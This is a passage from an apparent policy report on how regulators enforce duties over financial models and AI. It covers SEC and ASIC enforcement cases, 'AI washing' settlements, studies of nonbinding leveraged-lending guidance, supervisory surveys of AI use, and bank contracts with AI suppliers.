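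The company corrected that mistake but did not begin a full validation until the summer of 2013. It eventually found more than 50 errors in its models, including places where someone had entered 1.77 instead of 1.77%. In September 2013 it stopped using one of the models without telling investors or the fund's board.

The SEC's *In the Matter of AEGON USA Investment Management, LLC* (2018) charged breaches of fiduciary duty, misleading statements and inadequate compliance procedures. Negligence was enough for these charges, so the SEC did not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive investors. It also did not need a guideline on model validation to show what the adviser should have done, because the adviser's parent company already required its subsidiaries to test models before using them to manage money.

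Four Aegon companies agreed to pay $97.6 million, all of it for the affected investors. The SEC's *Transamerica Entities to Pay $97 Million to Investors* (2018) reports that two executives also paid penalties of $65,000 and $25,000. The former global chief investment officer, who paid the larger penalty, had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the funds' models worked. British regulators apply a similar test to senior managers.

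By March 2019, employees at Two Sigma, a much more sophisticated quantitative manager, had noticed weaknesses in the controls over some of its investment models, but the firm did not fix them until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. The SEC (2025) announced that the firm had repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

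The SEC later sued the employee, Jian Wu, alleging that he had manipulated the models to collect millions of dollars in pay (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). If the allegation is true, Two Sigma was the victim of a fraud and still breached its own duties by leaving its models exposed. The $90 million also covered a breach of the SEC's whistleblower rule, so not all of it can be attributed to weak controls.

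### How much the settlements prove

In the AXA Rosenberg and Aegon cases, the duty of care depended largely on what the firms had told their clients. The SEC reasoned that advertising a fund as model-driven implied that the model worked. It criticised AXA Rosenberg for lacking procedures to ensure that its model performed as the firm had said it would. On this reasoning, an adviser that used a bad model but never advertised it would have been harder to charge. The SEC went further in the Two Sigma case, saying the firm had breached its fiduciary duty by failing to deal reasonably with weaknesses it knew about.

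No judge tested any of these theories. The firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and the AXA Rosenberg and Aegon orders state that the findings do not bind anyone else. Lawyers still use the orders as guidance. Dorsey & Whitney (2018), drawing lessons from the Aegon case for quantitative managers, pointed out that the SEC had brought a similar compliance charge against AXA Rosenberg seven years earlier. The two orders show managers that the SEC expects someone other than the programmer to check the code, and roughly how much a firm may have to pay if nobody does.

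Firms that refuse to settle now have somewhat more leverage. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC cannot use its in-house judges to seek civil penalties for securities fraud. The law firm Paul, Weiss called the decision a loss for the SEC but thought its effect on enforcement was uncertain. An adviser in AXA Rosenberg's position could make the SEC prove fraud to a jury, but it would probably still prefer to settle because it would have to explain a cover-up and 608 damaged portfolios.

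### Knight Capital and a rule about controls

The SEC does have specific rules for some automated systems. Under its market access rule, adopted in 2010, brokers that send orders directly to an exchange must have controls to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes.

Knight Capital, one of the largest US share traders, broke this rule on 1 August 2012. A technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders. The eighth still contained an obsolete function, which the new type of order triggered. While trying to fill 212 small customer orders, the system made about four million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

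Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit did not stop anything because it was not connected to an automatic block. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in October 2013, in its first case under the rule.

| Case | Fault | Main duties charged | Sum | Did the SEC need a technology-specific rule? |
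|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg, 2011 | Unchecked code, then concealment | Fiduciary duty, truthful statements, compliance procedures | $217 million repaid; $25 million penalty | No |
| Knight Capital, 2013 | Faulty trading software with no effective limits | Market access rule | $12 million penalty | Yes |
| Aegon's US companies, 2018 | Unvalidated models that they advertised as working | Fiduciary duty, truthful statements, compliance procedures | $97.6 million, including a $36.3 million penalty | No |
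| Two Sigma, 2025 | Known weaknesses left open for more than four years | Fiduciary duty, compliance procedures, supervision | $165 million repaid; $90 million in penalties | No |

The market access rule mattered because Knight lost its own money. It had not deceived clients about its software or lost their savings, so the duties the SEC enforced against AXA Rosenberg would have been hard to apply. Under the market access rule, the missing control was itself a breach, and the SEC could have acted even if the bad trades had made a profit.

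But even the market access rule leaves room for judgment, because it requires a broker's controls to be "reasonably designed" and lets the broker set its own capital limits. Citigroup's British fine for a runaway trading algorithm also rested on both specific trading rules and broader duties. The market access rule applies whatever kind of program generates an order, so a broker that gave an AI agent access to an exchange would need the same kinds of limits as Knight.

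### What counts as adequate in Australia

Section 912A of Australia's Corporations Act requires financial firms licensed by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) to do everything necessary to provide their services "efficiently, honestly and fairly" and to have adequate risk-management systems. According to the legal journal LSJ, Australia had no detailed statutory standards for cybersecurity, so ASIC relied on these general duties when it sued RI Advice in 2020.

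RI Advice licensed a network of independently owned financial-advice practices, which held personal documents for tens of thousands of clients. Between 2014 and 2020, the practices had nine cybersecurity incidents. At one practice, everyone used the same password. At another, an intruder had access to the server for several months and compromised the personal information of several thousand clients.

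In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v RI Advice Group Pty Ltd* (2022), the two sides settled just before trial but still disagreed about how to judge efficiency. ASIC's submissions referred to the standard of performance that the public is entitled to expect. RI Advice objected, and Justice Rofe agreed with the firm. She reasoned that the public may expect a firm to have adequate security, but that this expectation does not determine which measures are adequate. The right comparison is with a reasonable person qualified in the field. A court makes the final decision, probably with the help of expert witnesses.

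Both sides had hired experts, but the case settled, so Justice Rofe never had to choose between their opinions. RI Advice admitted that it had taken too long to improve security across its network. In late 2019 it had given its practices a guide of 11 best practices, and the agreed period of breach ended in August 2021, when most of the firm's practices had put most of the guide into effect. So a voluntary guide that the firm had issued itself helped to mark when its systems became adequate.

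RI Advice paid no penalty, but it contributed A$750,000 to ASIC's legal costs and had to hire a consultant to identify any further improvements it needed.

ASIC did get a penalty from FIIG Securities, a bond dealer that controlled about A$3 billion of clients' assets. In May 2023 hackers downloaded 385 gigabytes of its data, and FIIG warned about 18,000 clients that they might be affected, according to ASIC (2026). Justice Derrington said that a successful attack does not prove that a firm's defences were inadequate, since no firm can prevent every attack. FIIG was liable for its poor precautions over the previous four years.

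In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited* (2026), he accepted that the standard should depend on five things:

- the nature of the firm's business, including its size and resources
- the personal information it held
- the value of its clients' assets and of the funds it advised on
- how likely and how harmful an attack would be
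- what the firm had promised its clients in contracts

These factors do not specify details such as password length, which came instead from facts that ASIC and FIIG had agreed. Those facts included FIIG's failure to install critical security updates within 30 days, to require at least 14 characters in the passwords for its most powerful accounts, and to check security alerts every day. FIIG had left one well-known flaw unrepaired for almost four years.

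The judgment cites no ASIC guidance. The law firm Allens (2026) nevertheless sees the outcome as evidence that ASIC is becoming more prescriptive about cybersecurity. Other licensees will probably treat the agreed list as a minimum, though they don't have to. Australian courts readily accept settlements that look appropriate, so nobody argued before Justice Derrington that 45 days or 12 characters would have been enough. A smaller firm with less sensitive data could still make that argument in court with expert evidence.

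FIIG's own policies influenced the court's decision more than any regulator's guideline did. The court declared that the firm had breached its duty to have adequate risk-management systems because it had not implemented its own controls.

FIIG paid a penalty of A$2.5 million, about a fifth of its net assets, and A$500,000 towards ASIC's costs. It had already spent about A$1.5 million cleaning up after the attack, which brought the total to A$4.5 million. Proper security would have cost roughly A$1.2 million over the whole period. But a firm that weighed only these costs, and put the chance of an attack followed by a lawsuit below about 27%, would still expect to save money by neglecting security, before counting any clients it might lose.

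An Australian court would probably treat AI testing as a similarly technical matter. An AI guideline would then carry the most weight if qualified witnesses testified that competent firms follow it. If they testified that hardly any firms do, ASIC would need better evidence.

### False claims about AI

Advisers and companies can also break the law by describing their AI falsely. In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases against investment advisers over what it called "AI washing". Delphia, a Toronto firm, had claimed to use machine learning to analyse its clients' personal data and predict which companies would do well, but it had not built this capability. In 2021 it admitted to SEC examiners that it had not used the data in this way, but it kept making similar claims. Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not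 support the claim.

Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. The SEC relied on the general ban on misleading clients and on its Marketing Rule, which forbids advisers to include in advertisements untrue statements of material fact or factual claims they have no reasonable basis to believe they can substantiate. Neither the ban nor the rule mentions AI. Sidley (2025) found that the SEC continued to enforce the Marketing Rule after the change of administration in January 2025.

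The SEC can punish a misstatement only if it is material. US courts treat a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. An adviser that claims its AI processes 10,000 news articles a day when it processes 9,800 has probably made an immaterial mistake, but an adviser that claims to use AI and has none has deceived its clients about how it chooses their investments. In the AXA Rosenberg order, the SEC reasoned that the coding error would have been important to clients because it partly explained their disappointing returns.

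When a fact concerns an event that may never happen, courts weigh how likely the event is against how much it would matter. A 1% chance that a model will lose half of a fund may therefore be more important to investors than a 50% chance that it will lose a thousandth of it, because the expected loss is ten times as large.

Courts also tend to dismiss vague boasts such as "cutting-edge technology" as ordinary sales talk, which gives firms a reason to be imprecise. The SEC can check a claim like "we test every model before release", so a firm is much safer saying "we take testing seriously", which tells investors almost nothing.

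The SEC has since applied the same duty to companies outside finance. Presto Automation sold restaurants an AI system for taking drive-through orders and said it removed the need for staff to take them, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders. The company settled in January 2025 and paid no penalty because of its cooperation, poor finances and the corrections it had made, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). In April 2025 the SEC sued Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, for allegedly raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the complaint, contract workers completed them by hand.

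### Why honesty does not make a system safe

In a hypothetical case, one adviser accurately tells its clients that it has never tested its trading model and that they could lose most of their money. Another puts its clients' savings into a cheap, reliable index fund but falsely claims that an advanced AI picked it. Only the second adviser has broken the duty to tell the truth, even though its clients are much safer.

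The SEC's case against Delphia was about its advertising, which described an algorithm that did not exist. Delphia could have complied by deleting the claim. A firm with a bad system can often take the same easy option and change its claims instead of the system. In March 2014, when Aegon's companies knew about the errors in their models, they revised the funds' prospectuses to say that the funds "may" use a quantitative model. Two months later, the adviser had an affiliate replace a reference to its econometric model with "a combination of qualitative and quantitative factors". Neither change disclosed the errors to investors.

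The duty to tell the truth can apply to the system itself when a statement implies something about how well the system works. To keep advertising its funds as model-driven honestly, Aegon had to either repair the models or admit that they were faulty. An adviser also owes its clients care and loyalty, so the frank warning given by the adviser in the first invented example would not excuse everything it did with their money.

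A company that sells its shares to investors has no comparable duty to them to make its products safe. An AI developer's statements to its investors would have to be truthful, but that requirement would not by itself oblige the developer to test a model or delay its release.

### The brokerage supervision rule

US brokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as well as the SEC. FINRA is a private body that writes binding rules for its member firms, examines the firms and can fine or expel them. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to supervise its staff through a system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules.

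In June 2024, FINRA reminded its members in Regulatory Notice 24-09 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, whether a firm builds the tool or buys it. FINRA said the notice created no new requirements, but that if a firm uses AI as part of its supervision, its procedures should address the model's accuracy and reliability, data quality, and privacy.

Suppose a brokerage uses a language model to search a million staff emails a month for promises of guaranteed profits, and the model flags 200. Unless the firm has some reason to believe that the other 999,800 are harmless, it is hardly supervising its staff. FINRA could have made that argument under Rule 3110 without publishing anything about AI. The notice mainly makes it harder for the firm to say that it had not thought of the problem.

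The rule is harder to apply to AI agents because it requires firms to supervise the people who work for them, and an agent that contacts customers on its own is not a person. FINRA would probably have to hold the firm responsible through the employees who deployed the agent and were supposed to monitor it. This should be easy if one broker uses one agent, but harder if dozens of departments share an agent.

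### The rule the SEC withdrew

In July 2023 the SEC proposed, but did not adopt, a rule that would have required brokers and advisers to identify conflicts of interest in their use of predictive data analytics. If a system put the firm's interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, and telling investors about it would not have been enough.

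The proposal covered almost any algorithm or model that predicts or guides investors' behaviour, and critics complained that it could apply to an ordinary spreadsheet. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew it along with 13 other proposals from the previous administration.

The withdrawal left existing duties in place, but they do not cover everything the rule would have. A trading app, for example, might earn money each time a customer trades. Its software detects that one customer trades most when she gets late-night alerts about fast-moving shares, so it sends her more of them. The SEC's best-interest rule requires a broker to put a retail customer's interests first when it recommends an investment, but if the alerts only report prices, the broker can argue that it has recommended nothing. The alerts may also be accurate, in which case the duty to tell the truth would not help her either. The proposed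 rule would have required the firm to deal with the conflict whether or not the alert counted as a recommendation.

### What SEC examiners are looking for now

Without a rule on AI, firms look to the priorities that SEC examiners publish each year to see what they will check. The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) opens with a disclaimer that the text has no legal force and creates no new obligations. But AltsWire reported that examiners planned to review whether firms' statements about their AI were accurate, which gave an adviser that had exaggerated good reason to correct its website before an examination.

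The SEC (2026) announced its priorities for fiscal 2027 in October. The priorities refer to AI as "super intelligence" throughout, which Hunter (2026), in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities*, attributes to the same executive order that changed the OCC's vocabulary. Security is prominent this time, and Law360's *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks* reports that the SEC will scrutinise firms' use of AI to make sure they can protect themselves against attacks. Almazora's (2026) *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* reports that examiners will also look at older concerns, such as conflicts over fees and the sale of complex products.

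The current SEC seems less interested in punishing poor procedures for their own sake. The previous Commission imposed $2.3 billion in penalties on firms that had failed to keep records of staff messages sent outside official channels. The current one called those cases an inappropriate use of resources that did little to protect investors, in the SEC's *Addendum to Division of Enforcement Press Release* (2026). An adviser with a thin testing manual and no losses is therefore probably less likely to face enforcement than it was in 2024, but one that lies to investors about its AI is still an obvious target. The SEC settled with Two Sigma four days before the change of administration. The new leadership brought its case over the same models against the employee who allegedly manipulated them.

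## How much nonbinding guidance changes behaviour

Enforcement cases involve only the few firms that a supervisor caught. Parrillo's interviews explain why other firms follow guidance, but not how much it changes what they do. The best measurements come from outside AI. In 2013 the US banking agencies issued guidance on leveraged lending, meaning loans to companies with high debt relative to their earnings. Economists could measure this lending before and after the guidance, but the quality of AI controls is much harder to measure.

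### What the agencies wanted from lenders

Leveraged loans usually pay for a single large deal, such as a private-equity firm's purchase of a company. Most are syndicated, meaning one bank arranges the loan and other lenders each take a share. This lending grew quickly after the 2008 financial crisis. In March 2013 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced their 2001 guidance with the *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*, which covered how banks should assess borrowers, rate the loans' risk and deal with loans that go bad.

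According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017), the new text included a warning that debt of more than six times a company's annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization "raises concerns for most industries". The agencies also treated a borrower's ability to repay at least half its total debt within five to seven years as evidence that the debt was manageable.

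Suppose a company earns $100 million a year on this measure and would owe $650 million after a buyout, or 6.5 times its earnings. If it has $40 million a year left for repayments, it can repay $280 million in seven years, or 43% of the debt. The loan looks worrying on both tests, although no law forbids a bank from making it.

Banks had good reason to treat the tests as more than optional advice. The OCC (2013) told them to "consider and implement" every part that applied to them and said examiners would critically evaluate the results. According to White & Case's *Migration of corporate lending from banks to private credit*, a bank that made a loan outside the tests risked criticism and a lower rating, even if it planned to sell the whole loan. Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) describes supervisory letters and "coercive meetings", though Mayer Brown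 is a law firm with banks as clients.

On 7 November 2014 the agencies published answers to frequently asked questions (FAQs) that set out their expectations in much more detail. The FAQs did not make the guidance binding, so economists can compare banks' behaviour after each document to see whether banks responded to the original text or only to the later pressure and detail.

### Lending fell only after the clarification

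In *Prudential policies and their impact on credit in the United States*, Federal Reserve economists Calem, Correa and Lee (2017) used a confidential register of syndicated loans, kept by US supervisors, that shows the shares held by both banks and nonbanks. They tracked lenders every quarter from late 2009 to the third quarter of 2015, which gave them 56,712 observations.

The researchers used loans to companies rated below investment grade as a stand-in for leveraged loans and calculated their share of each lender's new syndicated term loans. They then compared each lender's share after the guidance, and again after the FAQs, with its usual share. To account for changes in borrower demand, they adjusted for interest rates, market volatility, bond spreads and the popularity of junk bonds.

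The 2013 guidance did not measurably restrain banks' risky lending. The risky share of their new term loans rose slightly in the first quarter after it. After the FAQs, banks cut that share by 15 to 26 percentage points, depending on how many quarters are counted. The average bank's share had been 71%, so the cut would have lowered it to between 45% and 56%.

| Lenders | Change in the share of risky loans after the FAQs |
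|---|---|
| All banks | Down 15 to 26 percentage points |
| Banks among the 125 most active lenders | Down 15 to 37 points |
| US banks | Down 4 to 16 points, not always statistically significant |
| Foreign banks | Down 27 to 40 points |
| Nonbanks | No clear change |

Calem and colleagues treated foreign banks as outside the direct reach of the guidance, yet these banks seem to have cut lending more than American banks did. The researchers suggest that Europe's debt crisis had made foreign banks more cautious, and the gap mostly disappears among the most active lenders. Foreign banks were also not a clean comparison group, because US supervisors oversee their American branches. Still, the large fall in lending at banks that supposedly had less reason to respond is a reason to doubt that the FAQs caused the whole fall.

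Calem and colleagues ruled out one other explanation for the cut in lending, which was that banks feared the Federal Reserve's 2015 stress test. The test checked whether large banks could survive a severe downturn, including a sharp fall in the quality of corporate loans, but banks that were not subject to it also cut back. They could not rule out every other cause. For example, oil prices roughly halved in the second half of 2014, which hurt many indebted energy companies.

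There was also no detectable cut in the riskiest loans, those equivalent to a rating of CCC or below, so banks mostly gave up loans in the two grades just under investment grade, BB and B.

A second Federal Reserve team, Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), used a commercial database of syndicated loans in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*. They divided lenders into three groups: the largest banks, which a special Federal Reserve committee supervises closely; other banks; and nonbanks. They also found that banks responded only after the agencies clarified the guidance, but in their data the cut came mainly from the closely supervised banks.

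Both groups of banks had received the same nonbinding text, so the difference between them suggests that close supervision explains much of the text's effect. However, Calem and colleagues found similar cuts at banks inside and outside the stress tests. The two studies divide banks differently and use different data, so they do not directly contradict each other, but the evidence that close supervision mattered comes mainly from one of them.

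Neither study can separate the effect of the FAQs from the effect of what examiners were doing at the time. Calem and colleagues acknowledge that the FAQs may have been the culmination of months of discussion between banks and supervisors. If so, publishing the FAQs without those discussions might have achieved much less.

In an earlier case, US supervisors issued guidance in 2006 on banks with heavy concentrations of commercial property loans. The economists Bassett and Marsh found that it significantly affected the growth of such lending at the banks it most concerned. Their finding supports the view that nonbinding guidance can change how much banks lend, though this effect is also hard to measure because a property boom was about to end.

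### Where the loans went

Kim and colleagues found that after the clarification, leveraged lending moved to nonbanks, which do not answer to bank examiners. They found no sign that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks. Nonbanks also borrowed more from banks, possibly to fund the new loans. The researchers concluded that the guidance had reduced banks' leveraged lending, but that it was less clear whether it had made the financial system safer.

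Calem and colleagues could easily have missed this shift of risky lending to nonbanks. Risky loans already made up almost all of nonbanks' syndicated term lending, so that share could hardly rise however much they lent. The register also left out loans that nonbanks had arranged themselves.

A bank that lends to a nonbank takes less risk than one that lends directly to the indebted company. If a fund holds $100 million of leveraged loans and borrowed $40 million of that from a bank, the fund's investors bear the first $60 million of losses before the bank loses anything. So the guidance could have made banks safer even though the same companies ended up with the same debts, but the bank's supervisor now has much less information about the underlying loans.

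The OCC and the FDIC later blamed the guidance for banks losing significant market share to nonbanks. Bowman of the Federal Reserve put more emphasis on capital rules. Under those rules, a bank generally counts the full value of a $100 million corporate loan when it calculates how much capital it needs. If it lends the same sum to a private-credit fund, which lends investors' money directly to companies, it can sometimes count as little as $20 million.

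White & Case also gives commercial reasons for the shift. Low interest rates led investors to look for higher returns, private-equity firms wanted more loans for buyouts, and private lenders could act faster because they didn't have to assemble a syndicate. The guidance probably sped up a shift that would have happened anyway, and nobody has a reliable figure for how much of it the guidance caused.

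*Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026) reports a Boston Federal Reserve finding that bank lending to private credit had increased over the past decade, although information about this market is limited. In October 2026 the Federal Reserve was examining how Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks valued private-credit loans, and asking about their exposure and collateral, according to *Private-credit worries spur Fed review* (Dimauro, 2026).

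AI use could shift in a similar way. A bank worried about its examiners might stop using an opaque model to approve small loans, then finance an online lender that uses one. A survey of banks would show an improvement, but borrowers would still face an opaque model, now at a firm that federal examiners rarely visit.

### The guidance loses its force

Senator Pat Toomey asked Congress's audit office, GAO, whether the leveraged-lending guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Under the Act, agencies must send new rules to Congress before the rules can take effect, and Congress can overturn them. The banking agencies had not sent the guidance to Congress. They argued that it created no binding standards and that the document said it was not a rule.

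GAO agreed in October 2017 that the guidance was not binding, but decided that it was still a rule and therefore subject to review by Congress. The Act's definition of a rule includes general statements of policy, and an agency cannot avoid that definition by choosing a different label.

The agencies soon softened their tone. In February 2018 Joseph Otting, then head of the OCC, said banks could lend outside the guidance as long as they did so safely. That September the five agencies issued a joint statement on the limits of guidance. A&O Shearman's *Banks Could Remain Cautiously Optimistic After Leverage Guidance Clarification* suggests that GAO's decision may have been one reason for the statement.

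The guidance remained in place until 5 December 2025, when the OCC (2025) and the FDIC withdrew it along with the FAQs. They called both documents overly restrictive, said the guidance had unintentionally covered some loans to financially strong companies, and noted that nobody had submitted it to Congress. They promised to seek public comment on any future guidance on the subject.

Banks still have to lend prudently. The two agencies replaced the old texts with eight general principles. Under these, each bank defines a leveraged loan for itself and considers whether the borrower can reduce its debt "over a reasonable period". Examiners will still review the loans, but they can no longer cite the six-times figure and must base any objection on the general duty to lend prudently.

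The Federal Reserve did not join the withdrawal. After a May 2026 speech by Bowman, White & Case noted that the Fed had still not announced a decision, but doubted that Fed examiners were treating the guidance as more than nonbinding advice.

### What surveys show about AI

Supervisors mostly have to ask banks how well they control their AI, because no register records it. The Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of 118 UK firms in November 2024. Three-quarters of the firms used AI, and 84% had someone accountable for their AI framework. But only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used. Another 46% said they understood it partially, largely because other companies had built it.

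In an October 2024 report, Australia's ASIC reviewed 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advisers, which had described 624 uses of AI as of December 2023. Only just over half of the firms had policies that considered fairness or bias towards consumers, and even fewer had policies on telling customers about AI.

Switzerland's financial supervisor, FINMA, surveyed about 400 institutions between November 2024 and January 2025. About half used AI or were developing their first systems, and about half of those had an AI strategy. In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) reported in May 2025 that, of 93 health insurers, 84% used AI and 92% said they had governance principles modelled on the NAIC's.

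These percentages are not comparable because they measure different things, such as whether a firm has a strategy, a fairness policy or an accountable executive. All four surveys also came before AI agents spread widely in finance, so they are a poor guide to how firms control agents today. Firms were describing themselves to their own supervisors, which gave them a reason to sound organised.

The high figures may overstate the guidelines' effect. British firms were already subject to the Senior Managers regime, and many would have named someone responsible for AI even if no supervisor had published anything about it. The Swiss survey may mix answers from before and after the regulator's guidance, because FINMA published guidance on AI governance in December 2024, while the survey was still open.

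Supervisors also tend to base guidance on what good firms already do, as MAS did with AI inventories. If a survey in 2028 finds that most Singapore banks keep an inventory, part of the explanation will be that some banks already kept one before MAS wrote its guidance.

The guidelines coincided with other events that could each have led a board to ask for an AI policy. Generative AI spread quickly after late 2022, the European Union passed its AI Act, and companies read about chatbots that had embarrassed the firms using them.

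Comparing firms that a guideline covers with firms it doesn't would help estimate its effect. Suppose a supervisor issues a guideline to banks but not to payment companies. Over two years, the share of banks with an AI inventory rises from 40% to 70%, while the share of payment companies with one rises from 35% to 60%. The estimated effect of the guideline is the difference between the 30-point and 25-point rises, or five points. This estimate assumes that both shares would have risen by the same amount without the guideline.

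### When only the paperwork improves

Examiners can check documents much more easily than they can check how a system behaves. Because firms know this, a guideline can lead them to improve their documentation without improving the system.

The leveraged-lending guidance created a lot of paperwork. The Federal Reserve suggested that banks keep records including written risk objectives and, for each loan, a chronological explanation of changes to the borrower's business plan. A bank could have kept perfect records and still made the same loans. The two studies are valuable because the economists counted loans instead of examining these records.

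Even numerical limits leave room for cosmetic changes. The company with $100 million of earnings and $650 million of debt fails the six-times test. If its bank agrees to count $10 million of savings that the new owners expect to make, earnings become $110 million and the ratio drops to 5.9, although the company has the same debt and no more cash to repay it.

AI guidelines are more prone to this problem because they contain few numbers. The hypothetical bank whose credit officers spent 11 seconds on each refusal could respond to a guideline by adding a mandatory field for reasons, and the officers could paste in "model assessment confirmed" 9,000 times. Every file would then have a recorded reason, but a wrongly refused applicant would have no better chance of getting credit than before.

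Better records could plausibly lead to better AI systems after a year or two. A bank has to know which AI systems it has before it can test them, and an executive named as responsible for them has a reason to ask difficult questions. But the surveys cover only the records, so they cannot show whether the systems improve.

### A better test

The invented bank promised a test with 50 planted mistakes but never ran it. A supervisor could run that test at a sample of banks before and after a guideline takes effect. If officers caught 12 mistakes on average before and 13 after, the guideline would have changed little, regardless of what the files showed. If they caught 12 before and 35 after, while officers at similar banks not covered by the guideline still caught about 12, that would be strong evidence that the guideline had an effect.

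The experience with leveraged lending suggests randomly splitting the banks that receive the guideline into two halves. Banks in one half would get only the text, while those in the other would also get an examiner's visit and detailed answers to their questions. This would separate the effect of publication from the effect of supervision, which neither of the leveraged-lending studies could do. Supervisors may dislike leaving half the banks unvisited, but they have too few AI specialists to visit every bank at once, so they could draw lots to decide which banks to visit first.

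Researchers could run a cheaper test by comparing US states that have adopted the NAIC's AI bulletin with those that have not, using complaints, wrongly rejected claims and unexplained price differences before and after adoption. They would have to focus on insurers that operate in a single state, because a national insurer would probably run one AI programme everywhere and spread the bulletin's effect to states that have not adopted it.

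The researchers would also need to track where customers go. If supervised firms stop using a risky system and their customers move to unsupervised firms that still use it, a study of only the supervised firms will appear to show progress, as the banks' shrinking share of leveraged loans once did.

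## How financial duties reach the companies that build models

Outside suppliers provide many of the AI systems that supervisors ask financial firms about. They provided 53% of the systems that UK financial firms rated as highly material in a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, up from 35% in 2024, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. Most respondents (81%) relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

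A bank's duties do not bind the company that built its model. But a supervisor can press the bank to impose requirements on the developer by contract, or oversee the developer directly if the law treats it as a critical supplier. A developer also has its own duties if it or a sister company holds a financial licence.

### What a bank has to ask for

Banks remain responsible for the work they hand to suppliers. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that Singapore's AI guidelines apply this principle to AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. The FSB's practice on suppliers is based on the same principle. US banking agencies issued nonbinding guidance in 2023 that covers supplier relationships from planning and background checks through the contract and monitoring to termination.

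Suppose a bank wants to use a frontier model to stop fraudulent payments. Before signing a contract, it asks the developer for the model's test results, then runs its own tests on old payments. It also asks for the right to audit the service, prompt notice of incidents, and enough time to move to another model if the relationship ends. The developer has no duty to the bank's supervisor to agree to these terms, but once the developer signs the contract, the bank can enforce them in court.

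The EU has turned many of these requests into law. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets terms for financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers. The strictest terms apply when a service supports a "critical or important" function, meaning one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or compliance. Access to an AI model over the internet would normally count as a technology service. The EBA's new guidelines on third-party risk cover other kinds of supplier, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026).

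| What the bank wants | DORA, for a critical or important function | US guidance of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable performance | The contract must set measurable service levels | The bank should consider performance measures |
| Audit | The bank and its supervisor must have rights to inspect and audit | The bank should consider audit rights and independent reports |
| Notice of problems | The supplier must report developments that could materially affect the service | The bank should consider when the supplier has to notify it |
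| Exit | The supplier must provide an adequate transition period | The bank should consider how to end the contract and move the work |

The DORA terms mostly protect the security and continuity of a service, so they deal better with a server that breaks down than with a model that keeps running but gets worse. In the earlier British example, far fewer vulnerable customers got help after a supplier updated its model. If the same thing happened at an EU bank whose contract promised only 99.9% availability, the supplier could still meet its service level. The bank would need the contract also to require notice of model updates, or to set a target for how many vulnerable customers the system should find.

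### What a developer is willing to sign

A bank that pays $5 million a year to a developer with $20 billion in revenue provides 0.025% of that revenue, so the developer may not mind if the bank threatens to leave over an audit clause.

The standard terms that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading US developers, published for business customers in 2025 offered services "as is" and generally capped liability at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. A bank that paid $5 million over that period and lost $50 million because of a faulty model could recover at most a tenth of its loss. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but those contracts are usually private, so outsiders cannot tell what terms banks have obtained.

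In 2023, the US agencies advised a bank with little negotiating power to understand the risks the contract leaves it with and decide whether it can accept them. If it can't, it should consider using another supplier or doing the work itself. The agencies also suggested that banks might get better terms by negotiating as a group.

DORA strengthens an EU bank's bargaining position because the bank cannot lawfully drop the required clauses. A developer that refuses them for critical functions loses that business from every EU bank. The large cloud companies responded by publishing standard DORA terms. A bank may therefore get a better contract by buying a developer's model through a cloud company, although the cloud company may know little about how the developer trained and tested the model.

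An audit right can also achieve less than a bank hopes. DORA lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers, and a developer with thousands of customers will often offer an independent security report instead. Such a report can show that the developer controls who has access to its servers, but not how often the model mistakes a legitimate payment for fraud. In the 2026 UK survey, 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on using suppliers' AI, and 54% had difficulty applying model-risk principles to suppliers' models.

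### Direct oversight in the European Union

DORA also lets the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. To choose these suppliers, the authorities start with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes. They then apply four criteria, which Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) discusses: how badly the supplier's failure would affect the financial system, how important its customers are, how much those customers rely on it for critical or important functions, and how easily they could replace it.

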